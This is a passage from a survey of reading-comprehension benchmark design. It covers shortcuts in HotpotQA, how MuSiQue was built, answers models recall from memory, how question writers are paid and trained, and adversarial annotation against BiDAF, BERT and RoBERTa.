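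Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand to see what made the short route possible:

- In 35, the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobo. Another question asks which government post an actress held, after identifying her by a film role. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government post.
- In 26, the question contained a description that it didn't need. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the description, and better distractors would not change this.
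- In 8, the question had only one step to begin with.
- In 4, the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous.

The remaining 27 needed both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that only 6% of questions needed just one. Min and colleagues looked only at bridge questions here, and they also used a different standard. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning that a question calls for, while Min and colleagues looked for any other way to get the answer from the ten paragraphs. Their standard is the better guide to what a score means, because training rewards a model for any method that produces the right answer.

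Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On those that clearly need two paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the single-paragraph model scored 54.46, close to the score expected from guessing between two options.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) found that models that process each sentence separately could still solve many HotpotQA questions, and that turning the questions into multiple choice makes them easy to exploit.

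Weak distractors may be the most common problem, but replacing them with stronger ones made few questions impossible to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs that shared the most words with each question and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 with these distractors, but recovered to 60.10 after they retrained it with distractors chosen in the same way. Most of the fall had therefore occurred because the model had not been trained on this kind of distractor.

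### MuSiQue: joining questions so that each step needs the last

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) named this behaviour disconnected reasoning and introduced a test for it. A model uses disconnected reasoning if it gets the answer without using the information in one supporting fact to find or interpret the other. Researchers run the model twice, removing a different one of the two supporting facts each time, and keep the answer that the model scores more highly. If that answer is correct, the model did not need to connect the facts. The bonobo question fails the test because a model can answer it without the paragraph about the reserve.

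*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to design questions, starting from simple arithmetic. If a model answers each step of a question correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all k steps with probability pᵏ. Let r be the probability that it can answer the last step without the earlier answers. If p is 0.8, the model completes two steps 64% of the time, three steps 51% of the time and four steps 41% of the time. If r is 0.6, it does better on the three- and four-step questions by answering the last step directly. Adding steps doesn't by itself force a model to reason through them, so the designer also has to push r below pᵏ.

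HotpotQA's writers wrote each question as a whole, which made the result difficult to control. Trivedi and colleagues instead collected existing single-step questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD, and joined them in stages.

1. **Find pairs that fit together.** Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other and their supporting paragraphs are different. Programs checked that the name meant the same person or place in both.
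2. **Remove pairs whose steps are not connected.** The researchers deleted the linking name from the later question and gave it to trained models with its supporting paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the pair was dropped. They also dropped pairs whose opening question the models could answer with no text at all.
3. **Build longer chains.** They combined the surviving pairs into questions with two, three or four steps.
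4. **Separate training from testing.** No single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the development or test sets.
5. **Add distractors.** Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are supporting paragraphs from other single-step questions, so they look like paragraphs that might contain an answer.
6. **Write the final question.** Crowd workers turned each chain into one natural question and rejected those in which the linking names did not match.

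One resulting question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Deleting the linking name turns the last step into a question about the currency of an unnamed place. A model should be able to answer that only if the paragraphs mention a single currency, the same weakness as the single animal in the bonobo example.

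Only 26.5% of the later questions passed the second stage. For the rest, the models didn't need the earlier answer, even though the wording seemed to require it. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, some of which are still disconnected. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test on the development set with models trained on MuSiQue itself, about a fifth of the later questions would have failed.

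They also rebuilt the dataset with individual precautions left out. The table gives F1 scores on the development set for a model that can use only one paragraph, a model given all the paragraphs but not the question, and a model given both.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | No question | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
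| No filter for disconnected pairs | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, seeing the other 19 paragraphs raised the score by only 1.4 points, compared with about 10 in the released version. A program worded the questions in the unfiltered version, which may have affected the scores. The random split weakened the benchmark even more, because it put the same single-step questions and paragraphs on both sides of the split. A model could then score 69.5 without seeing the question. Part of MuSiQue's difficulty therefore comes from preventing models from memorising the training set, which has little to do with the number of steps.

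On HotpotQA, the same kind of single-paragraph model scored 64.8, about twice its score on MuSiQue. The score for disconnected reasoning fell from 68.8 on HotpotQA to 37.8 on MuSiQue. The same group of workers also scored lower on MuSiQue (78.0 F1) than on HotpotQA (84.5 F1), so the fall in the models' scores is not entirely due to MuSiQue having fewer shortcuts.

A system that split each question into parts and answered them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. A model that read the whole text at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. A model that often skips to the last step should show this flat pattern, though longer questions may also differ in other ways. The overall average does not show this difference between the two systems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still tests models on MuSiQue's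 2,417 development questions, 1,252 of which have only two steps.

To make shortcuts even less useful, Trivedi and colleagues gave every question an unanswerable twin. The twin has the same wording and almost the same paragraphs, but the answer to one of the steps is missing. For example, the paragraphs for the twin of the Billy Giles question might leave out where Giles died. A model that only looks for a currency would still answer "pound sterling", when it should report that the text doesn't contain enough information. A model gets no credit for the pair unless it correctly identifies which version is answerable.

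On the test set, this cut the single-paragraph model's score from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model that could use several paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The twins separate the two kinds of model far better than the ordinary questions do, because a model that reads one paragraph usually cannot detect that another is missing. The twins also contain errors. One of the researchers judged by hand whether 50 of the questions were answerable and disagreed with the dataset's label on five.

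### Answers that the model already remembers

These precautions concern what a model can get from the supplied text, but a model may also have learned the answer in training. In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, 1,000 questions from each benchmark without the paragraphs.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no text | 39.5 | 17.8 |
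| F1, no text | 53.2 | 29.1 |
| Exact match, with GRASP | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| F1, with GRASP | 77.2 | 65.1 |

GRASP uses Gemini too, but splits each question into smaller ones and searches a collection of paragraphs for each answer. Exact match was about 24 points higher with the text than without it on HotpotQA, and 33 points higher on MuSiQue. A high score on MuSiQue is therefore better evidence that a system used the text, although Gemini answered more than a sixth of MuSiQue questions without it.

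Answering from memory has become a bigger problem as models have improved. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to answer from the question alone. It scored 19.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 4.6 on MuSiQue. The gap between BART's 4.6 and Gemini's 29.1 is too large for differences between the samples to explain. Models have since learned much more about the people and places in MuSiQue's questions. MuSiQue's filter removed opening questions that 2021 models could answer without the text, but a newer model can answer many of those that passed.

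The bonobo question can be used to distinguish a remembered answer from a shortcut in the text. If the paragraph were edited to give the animal an invented former name, a model relying on memory would still answer "pygmy chimpanzee". A model using the text would give the invented name, whether it took the shortcut or followed both steps. Adding a second animal with a different former name would then distinguish the shortcut from the two-step reading. Better distractors can therefore block a shortcut, but they don't stop a model from answering from memory.

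Hiding all the text, as Jenkins and colleagues did, rules out shortcuts in the paragraphs but doesn't completely isolate memory. Some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers, such as yes and no, so a model can guess correctly. A model that answers correctly without the text may also have reasoned through every step. It might have memorized that Giles died in Belfast and which currency people use there, and combining those facts would be multi-step reasoning but not reading comprehension. Some answers may also come from contamination, since both benchmarks are public.

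A model's memory can also lower its score. Jenkins and colleagues examined 50 of GRASP's wrong answers on MuSiQue and found that in some, the model had the right evidence but answered from its prior knowledge instead. In six others the benchmark was at fault because it had joined questions about different people or places with the same name, such as Francis Bacon the painter and Francis Bacon the philosopher, or the Atlantas in Georgia and Michigan. Neither the programs that compared the names nor the crowd workers had caught these mismatches, so a system that correctly distinguished the two Bacons was marked wrong.

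### Missing the evidence or failing to combine it

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed one of the paragraphs it needed, or found both and failed to connect them. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to tell these failures apart using 1,246 two-step MuSiQue questions. Each question came with 18 documents, and the researchers varied the positions of the two that were needed. They tested five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results describe fairly small models.

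Accuracy depended mostly on whether the needed documents were in the first, middle or final third of the text, and much less on the distance between them. Ministral-8B, for example, answered 29.7% of the questions correctly when both documents were in the first third and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, below the average of the two (24.2%). Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", because the document that is harder to notice limits the whole answer. The effect was milder in Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 35.7% and 28.2% in the same two positions and 30.1% with the documents split between them.

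Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction that told the model which two documents contained the answer. When both were in the final third, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. Some of the errors therefore came from overlooking a document. But the instruction also leaves the model with two documents to use instead of 18, which may make it easier to combine them, so the researchers treat the gain as an upper limit on the errors caused by overlooking evidence.

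Qwen3-8B can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. When it wrote out its reasoning, it did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. The order of the documents can thus change the score of a model that answers immediately, even though the question needs the same two facts each time, but it seems to matter much less when the model writes out its reasoning first.

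MuSiQue uses real people and places, so models could have answered some questions correctly from memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used 402 questions from NeoQA, a benchmark about invented events that no model could remember from real news or Wikipedia. The position of the documents mattered less on NeoQA. But its questions also have a different structure, connecting several events instead of following a chain of names, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to the absence of remembered answers. If anything, remembered answers should reduce the effect in MuSiQue, since a model that already knows the answer can give it wherever the documents are.

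## Instructing, training and paying question writers

Honest mistakes may explain why so many of the questions written for MultiRC could be answered from a single sentence, but crowd workers' pay also discourages difficult questions. A worker who gets a fixed sum per question earns more per hour by writing faster, and literal questions are the fastest to write. To produce "Who sold the business in 1912?", a writer only has to replace the subject of a sentence with "who". The question about the number of boats at the end of 1905 takes longer, because the writer has to work out the total and check that a careful reader could not reach a different one. The writer earns no more for this extra work, and may earn nothing if a checker finds the question ambiguous.

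*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) points out that workers who want to maximise their hourly pay reuse patterns that have worked before. A benchmark designer can try to counter this through instructions, training or pay, or by choosing different passages and writers.

### Justifications and feedback

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data*, tested some of these measures in a randomised trial (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They assigned workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to one of four groups, each of which wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions:

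- The baseline group read instructions with good and bad examples, then wrote two questions about each passage.
- The justification group also explained how to reach each answer and what made the question challenging.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and wrote three small batches of practice questions, which researchers graded.
- The crowd-feedback group had the same training, but after the first batch its best workers did the grading.

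The tutorial showed workers pairs of questions and asked which was less ambiguous, which was harder or more creative, or which had more tempting wrong answers. After each practice batch, workers learned how their scores compared with the average and which of their questions had done best and worst. The top 80% went on to the next batch and received a bonus of $5, $7 or $10. A fifth of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

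Nangia and colleagues measured difficulty as the gap between human and model accuracy. The table covers questions for which all the human checkers agreed on the answer. UnifiedQA is a model trained on many question-answering datasets.

| Group | Cost per question | Human accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa gap | UnifiedQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
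| Justification | $2.00 | 98.7 | 93.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 98.6 | 88.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 99.3 | 85.4 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Models have improved greatly since 2021, so the differences between groups matter more here than the scores themselves.

Asking for justifications did not make the questions harder. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and almost all of them were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The others were usually specific and sensible. The requirement might therefore work better if designers also removed workers who paste in the same sentence each time, but the trial did not test this.

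Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap, but it also produced more questions that people disagreed about, which a designer might have to discard. In the sample that the researchers checked most closely, 271 of the 464 expert-feedback questions had unanimous answers, compared with 340 of the 482 baseline questions. Over that whole sample, UnifiedQA's gap was slightly smaller for expert feedback (3.0 points) than for the baseline (3.3). But judging from the scores, RoBERTa missed about 40 of the unanimous expert-feedback questions and only about 27 of the unanimous baseline ones, so expert feedback still yielded more questions that were both clear and hard for RoBERTa.

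The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from teaching. Workers who stayed to the end had learned from the feedback, but they had also passed several rounds of selection, and some may have been better writers from the start.

The crowd workers' grades were less useful because the workers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.65 among experts and 0.33 among crowd workers. The crowd-feedback group's questions became harder mainly between the first and second batches, the only stage when experts did the grading.

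Much of the extra difficulty seems to come from the answer options. Options in the expert-feedback questions averaged 9.1 words, compared with 3.7 in the baseline, where workers often copied one or two words from the passage. But 15% of the expert-feedback questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% of the baseline. Better wrong options also made it harder to guess the answer without seeing the question. With the question hidden, a model picked the right option 69.9% of the time in the baseline and 52.0% with expert feedback. This benefit might not carry over to DROP or SQuAD, whose questions have no answer options.

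Training cost about $120 for each worker who reached the final round, plus about half an hour of expert grading per worker. After that, each question cost $1.75, the same as in the baseline. If the same writers had produced ten times as many questions, the extra cost of training would have fallen from about $2 to about 20 cents a question. But the dataset would depend heavily on the habits of a few people, a problem that *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) had examined.

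### Paying for difficulty

Training shows workers what a hard question looks like, but a flat rate still gives them no reason to keep writing hard ones. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, therefore paid a bonus for difficulty. They hired 22 writers, many of them teachers or literature graduates, to write multiple-choice questions about articles of around 5,000 words and punctuation marks. Writers earned $12.50 for ten questions and another $1.20 for each question that met three conditions:

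1. Most people who read the whole article chose the writer's answer.
2. Most of them also judged the question answerable and unambiguous.
3. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the article got it wrong.

The first two conditions stop a writer from earning the bonus with a question that is merely confusing. Writers received it for an average of 4.2 questions out of ten, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour. Each question cost $9.10, including the cost of checking and of rejected questions. Half of the questions in the finished dataset were too hard for the hurried readers, but people with unlimited time answered 89.1% of those questions correctly.

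The hurried readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they became better at searching. A question that earned the bonus early on might therefore not have earned it later.

Designers can also pay writers a bonus for questions that a model gets wrong. In a 2022 study, Sugawara and colleagues paid half of their writers $2 a question, plus $1 if UnifiedQA answered it wrongly. Among questions with high human agreement, the gap between people and eight other models was 21.5 points on these writers' questions, compared with 8.8 on questions by writers who did not face a model. The bonus may not have been the main cause, because the writers who were offered it also saw the model's result immediately. Their questions were concentrated in fewer types, including generic questions and ones beginning "how many".

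For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) paid writers only once a question passed review. Writers then received 100 yuan, with up to 50 more for a long text and 50 for a hard question. If a question failed, its writer learned why and could revise it. When the researchers checked 70 of the finished questions, 68 were completely correct. Paying only for accepted questions makes careless work unprofitable, but writers also go unpaid when an honest attempt fails. *LongBench Pro* (2026) instead reports paying its 63 annotators 50 yuan an hour, after giving 12 of them two months of special training. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't by itself reward better questions.

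### Choosing passages

Sugawara and colleagues tested whether harder passages lead to harder questions, using 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, which ranged from the children's stories in MCTest to the graduate and law school admission exams in ReClor. Of the 1,050 workers who began the qualification tests to become question writers, only 72 passed.

The difficulty of the passages made almost no difference. Across all the valid questions, the correlation between a passage's length and the human–model gap was 0.01. For readability, Sugawara and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the American school grade a reader needs:

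grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Its correlation with the gap was −0.08, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Rare words and unpredictable sentences had no clear effect either. The children's stories produced the largest gap, 21.1 points on high-agreement questions, compared with 14.8 for the admission exams and 11.0 for articles from the magazine *Slate*. People scored higher on the stories than on the *Slate* articles, while models scored lower.

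The passage's source had more influence on the type of question. Admission exams and *Slate* articles led to more questions about logic, while stories led to more about time and place. Opinionated texts were better than Wikipedia for questions about an author's attitude. A designer who wants to test a particular skill therefore has good reason to choose passages that give writers material for questions on it, as DROP's designers did with football reports.

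QuALITY suggests that a text's source can affect question difficulty when texts are long. Among its questions, 54.7% of those about fiction were too hard for the hurried readers, compared with 40.0% for *Slate* and 26.2% for other non-fiction. This is compatible with the other result, because Pang and colleagues used whole articles and measured what people miss in 45 seconds. Keyword searches may work less well on fiction. Pang and colleagues also let writers skip passages they found boring or too technical, so no one had to write ten questions about unsuitable material.

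### When the examples become the dataset

Instructions usually include sample questions, because a phrase such as "requires complex reasoning" means little to someone new to the task. But writers may copy the wording of the samples as well as the skill they are meant to show. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this instruction bias. They identified the most common word pattern in the sample questions for each of 14 datasets. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the questions that writers produced.

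The table gives figures for five reading datasets. Quoref tests coreference, and ROPES requires readers to apply what a passage explains to a new situation.

| Dataset | Pattern | Sample questions | Training set | Test or development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | "How many" field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 7 of 10 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HotpotQA | "Which" or "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did" | 7 of 8 | 53.8% | 54.2% |
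| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 4 of 11 | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES | "Which" followed by such a verb | 6 of 14 | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| MultiRC | "What" followed by such a verb | 1 of 7 | 38.4% | 41.5% |

These figures alone do not prove that the samples caused the patterns. "What is" and "What did" are ordinary ways to begin a question, and a single sample can hardly explain two-fifths of MultiRC. DROP's passages would have led writers to ask about yards and touchdowns even without samples. Quoref is more convincing evidence of the samples' influence, since writers could have tested coreference in many ways without asking for a name.

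Parmar and colleagues also tested the cause more directly in a small experiment. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions from Quoref's instructions with and without the samples. The "What is the name" pattern made up 32% of the questions with the samples and 8% without them. In a similar test with questions about how long events last, "how long" fell from 68% to 38% without the samples. The experiment is too small to give precise estimates, but the effect is large in both tasks.

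Instruction bias can inflate a score if models do better on questions that follow the common pattern. On Quoref, the larger of two models scored 92.1 F1 on questions with the pattern and 81.1 on the rest, even after training on the full dataset. There was no such advantage on DROP, where NumNet+, a 2019 model with components for arithmetic, scored 76.0 on questions with the pattern and 78.9 on the rest.

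When Parmar and colleagues trained NumNet+ only on DROP's patterned questions, its score on the other questions fell to 31.8. They interpreted this as a failure to generalise beyond the pattern. Part of the drop may instead be due to answer type, because "how many" questions have numbers as answers and a model trained only on them gets no practice in answering with a name or a date.

Without sample questions, writers would have to guess what "hard" means, so Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the samples rather than removing them. Each writer could see a different random selection from a growing pool of good questions, while the designer watches for repeated wording. The designer could also give writers themes instead of samples, which would indicate what to ask about without supplying the first words of the question. Pang and colleagues suggested asking about characters' motives, or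 what would have happened if a character had chosen differently.

Language models can also follow instructions for writing questions without producing difficult ones. Gill and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, for DROP-style questions, and only a quarter of those from an early prompt followed the rules. After the researchers added several automatic checks and examples of nine kinds of reasoning, 88.7% did. But these questions were easier than DROP's own for o3-mini, a 2025 model, which scored 90.9 F1 on them and 74.3 on a sample of the originals. Some of that difference may come from a check for agreement among human readers, which the researchers applied to the generated questions.

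### Three writers' own account

Most reports on question writing come from the people who design the task, but in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing the questions themselves. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. For a competition, they wrote 100 questions, each answered by a span of the passage, and tried to make a strong model of the time answer wrongly.

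The scoring program recorded 45 successes. It also gave the model credit for ten answers that the writers considered wrong. With practice, the writers' success rate when working alone rose from 0% in the first session to 61% in the fourth.

Groups spent more working time on each successful question than individuals did. One person needed about 26 minutes, while pairs used a combined 46 minutes and groups of three used 74. The project average was about 40 minutes, or $10 a question at the $15 an hour that Nangia and colleagues used as their minimum. The writers also rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model, and their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately. The researchers suspect that this disagreement led to long discussions.

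In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report that teamwork went better for them in the same competition. They tested a list of strategies beforehand, worked in groups of up to about ten, and reached a success rate of 62%, the highest before the organisers' final check. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on a passage, which for ten people is 50 to 100 minutes of labour. Groups may therefore find better questions but use more labour on each one.

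The topic seemed to matter too. Romero Diaz and colleagues succeeded with all four science questions and five of seven on literature, but only six of 16 on history and eight of 23 on sport. The numbers are small, and the writers knew less about sport. They also found paragraphs full of facts and lists hard to use. DROP's designers, by contrast, had found history and football the easiest subjects. The answer format probably explains much of this difference, since DROP's writers could ask for a calculation but the competitors' answers had to be spans of text.

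That restriction also led the writers to produce awkward sentences, such as a question that begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". The researchers recommend that future projects also score questions for naturalness, to give writers a reason to avoid such phrasing.

### What each measure costs

With a small budget, it makes sense to start with suitable passages and varied sample questions, since neither costs much. Expert grading is most useful in the early batches, before a writer repeats the same habits in thousands of questions. The designer should pay bonuses only after finding a way to check that questions are answerable, because writers will otherwise earn them for confusing questions.

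| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | Very little | Writers understand the task | Writers copy the wording |
| Written justifications | About 25 cents a question | No gain in difficulty in the 2021 trial | Workers paste in empty remarks |
| Expert feedback and selection | About $120 per trained writer, plus grading time | More questions that are clear but hard for models | More disagreement over answers, and fewer writers |
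| Crowd feedback | About $85 more per trained writer | Uneven from one model to another | Graders disagree |
| Bonus for difficulty | $1.20 per qualifying question in QuALITY | Writers have a reason to make the effort | Writers aim at whatever triggers the bonus |
| Hourly pay | Wages even when few questions are usable | No reward for rushing | No reward for difficulty |
| Passage choice | Search and selection time | More questions of the intended kind | Hard passages with easy questions |
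| Specialist writers | 26 to 74 minutes of labour per success in the 2022 account | Deliberate strategies that writers can explain | Unnatural questions |

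## Accepting only questions that a model gets wrong

A bonus for difficult questions doesn't stop writers from submitting easy ones. A designer who wants only difficult questions can reject every question that an existing model answers correctly. In adversarial annotation, a writer sees how this model, called the adversary model, answers each question and keeps trying until it gets one wrong.

DROP's writers worked under a rule like this, but their adversary, BiDAF, could not produce many of the numerical answers. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) made the test fairer by keeping SQuAD's span answers and training each adversary on SQuAD. They ran the whole procedure three times, with a stronger adversary each time, to see how the choice of adversary affects the questions.

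### The annotation loop

1. A crowd worker reads a Wikipedia paragraph from SQuAD, types a question and highlights the answer. The question should have only one answer in the paragraph.
2. The adversary reads the paragraph and the question and selects a span of its own.
3. A program calculates the F1 score between the two spans. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again.
4. If it is 40% or lower, the worker wins and the question goes forward.
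5. For questions in the development and test sets, at least three other people try to answer. The question stays only if at least one of them gives an answer that matches the writer's.

The ferry passage can show how this works, with invented questions and model answers. Suppose a worker asks "Who sold the business in 1912?" and highlights "Ada Finch", and the model answers "Its owner, Ada Finch". The model's four words include both highlighted words, so F1 is 0.67. This counts as a correct answer, so the program rejects the question.

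The worker then asks "What left the company with only one boat?" and highlights "Fire". To answer, a reader has to notice that the company began with two boats and that the fire destroyed one. If the model answers "sold the business", F1 is 0 and the worker wins. The question can then enter the test set if one of the other people also answers "Fire".

Bartolo and colleagues set the F1 threshold as low as 40% so that workers could not win just because the model had highlighted an extra word. If the worker marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins. But the low threshold also means that the program can reject questions the model gets wrong. If the right answer were "Baltic Sea" and the model answered "North Sea", F1 would be 50% and the program would reject the question.

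### Three adversaries

The adversaries were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions with each: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question. The human scores below are for the test sets.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Share of attempts that beat the adversary | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
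| Share of checked questions that people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Human exact match | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |

RoBERTa scored 93.6 F1 on SQuAD, yet crowd workers beat it on 44% of their attempts. SQuAD's own questions had therefore failed to expose many of the mistakes RoBERTa made on the same kind of paragraph. But some of the workers' successes came from faulty questions. If the answerability figures hold for all the questions, workers beat BiDAF with an answerable question on roughly 52% of attempts, BERT on 40% and RoBERTa on 36%.

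Workers also earned less per hour against stronger models. They received $2 for a task of up to five successful questions, whichever model they faced. The average task took about nine minutes against BiDAF, twelve against BERT and eleven against RoBERTa, so pay fell from about $13 an hour to between $10 and $10.50. To discourage careless work, the researchers reviewed a sample of each worker's questions after every batch. They had approved 752 of the 1,386 people who took the training, and later removed 99 for poor work.

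Human F1 fell from 78.5 to 73.7 as the adversary grew stronger. The questions may have required more careful reading, or more of them may have been ambiguous, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the two are difficult to separate. The share of answerable questions also fell. The human scores exclude questions that nobody but their writer could answer, so the drop would probably have been larger if those questions had been included.

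None of these human scores is comparable with SQuAD's, because Bartolo and colleagues compared one randomly chosen person's answer with a single reference answer.

### What writers did to win

The simplest way to write a question that defeats a word-matching model is to avoid the passage's wording. In SQuAD, the longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words. The average is 2.2 for questions written to defeat BiDAF, 2.1 for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa. Most of the drop occurred with BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, perhaps because workers were all instructed to avoid the passage's wording.

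Bartolo and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from each dataset by the kind of reading they required. The passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written with BiDAF as the adversary. Workers paraphrased more, and against stronger models they wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or combining facts. They also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers, which are easy for models to find.

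Some of the resulting questions are good tests of reading. One paragraph describes a severe drought in the Amazon in 2010 and compares it with the drought of 2005. The question is what occurred in 2005 "and then again five years later". Another paragraph gives Warsaw's distance from several places, and the question is whether the city is closer to the Baltic Sea or Berlin.

Some questions test something other than reading comprehension. For a passage that lists the cast of the film *Stormy Monday*, one question is which of them is a musician. The answer is Sting, but the passage doesn't say he is a musician. Another passage explains that certain church conferences are subordinate to a General Conference, and the question is "What is not in charge?" That question was probably written only to confuse a model.

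The model's weaknesses also influenced which skills the questions tested. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think this is because BiDAF is worse at comparisons, so workers who tried them fooled it more often. A designer who uses this rule therefore gives up some control over what the benchmark covers.

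### How long the difficulty lasts

By design, each adversary scored 0 EM on the questions that workers wrote against it. To find out how much of this was due to chance, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

The new copies of BERT averaged 19.7 EM on the development questions that the original had got entirely wrong. The new copies of RoBERTa averaged 15.7, and those of BiDAF 10.7. So almost a fifth of the questions written against BERT exploited a quirk of one copy rather than a weakness of BERT in general. A new model that scored 19 on this set would have done no better than BERT trained with a different random seed. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using a group of models as the adversary, so that writers have to find weaknesses the models share.

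A dataset of questions that one model gets wrong can become much easier for a better model within a few years. BiDAF, a model from 2016, scored 5.5 F1 on test questions written to be too hard for it. In 2020, RoBERTa scored 73.2 F1 and 58.2 exact match (EM) on the same questions, close to the 78.5 F1 and 62.6 EM of non-expert people.

The questions written against RoBERTa left more room for improvement. RoBERTa scored 52.7 F1 on these questions, 21 points below people, even after training on SQuAD and all three new datasets. That was still much higher than the 26.7 it scored after training on SQuAD alone, so the questions had patterns that a model could learn.

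### Transfer to ordinary questions

A model trained on questions meant to defeat models might become worse at ordinary ones. To test this, Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from one source at a time and tested them on several datasets, including SQuAD, DROP and Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. From DROP and Natural Questions, they kept only the questions that a single span of the passage could answer, which excluded DROP's arithmetic questions. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

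| Source of training questions | SQuAD | DROP (spans only) | Natural Questions | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 55.4 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 52.6 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against BiDAF gave the best results on DROP and Natural Questions, and lowered its SQuAD score by less than three points. RoBERTa also did almost as well on questions written against RoBERTa as when it was trained on questions of that kind. Questions written against a weak model can therefore still help train a much stronger one, even when they no longer make a difficult test.

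Training questions written against stronger adversaries were less useful for teaching a model to answer ordinary questions. The score on SQuAD fell to 72.1, and the score on Natural Questions fell slightly below that of the model trained on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues think that stronger adversaries pushed writers further from the questions people normally ask. RoBERTa may also have been poor at learning from questions chosen because it could not answer them.

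The 16-point gain on DROP is less general than it looks, because DROP's writers had also worked against BiDAF. Of the sampled DROP questions, 60% involved comparisons, which were more common in the new dataset written against BiDAF than in the other two. BERT gained even more, rising from 28.9 to 50.6.

Training on both kinds of question together avoided most of the drop in SQuAD scores. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all of SQuAD, and 86.5 after training on SQuAD plus the questions written against RoBERTa. BiDAF, however, could not learn from any of the new datasets. Training it on one of them instead of SQuAD questions lowered its SQuAD score from 54.3 to about 20.

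### Attacking the model again after each repair

If a dataset becomes easier once models have trained on it, a designer can retrain the model that the writers are trying to fool and ask them to find new mistakes. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this in three rounds.

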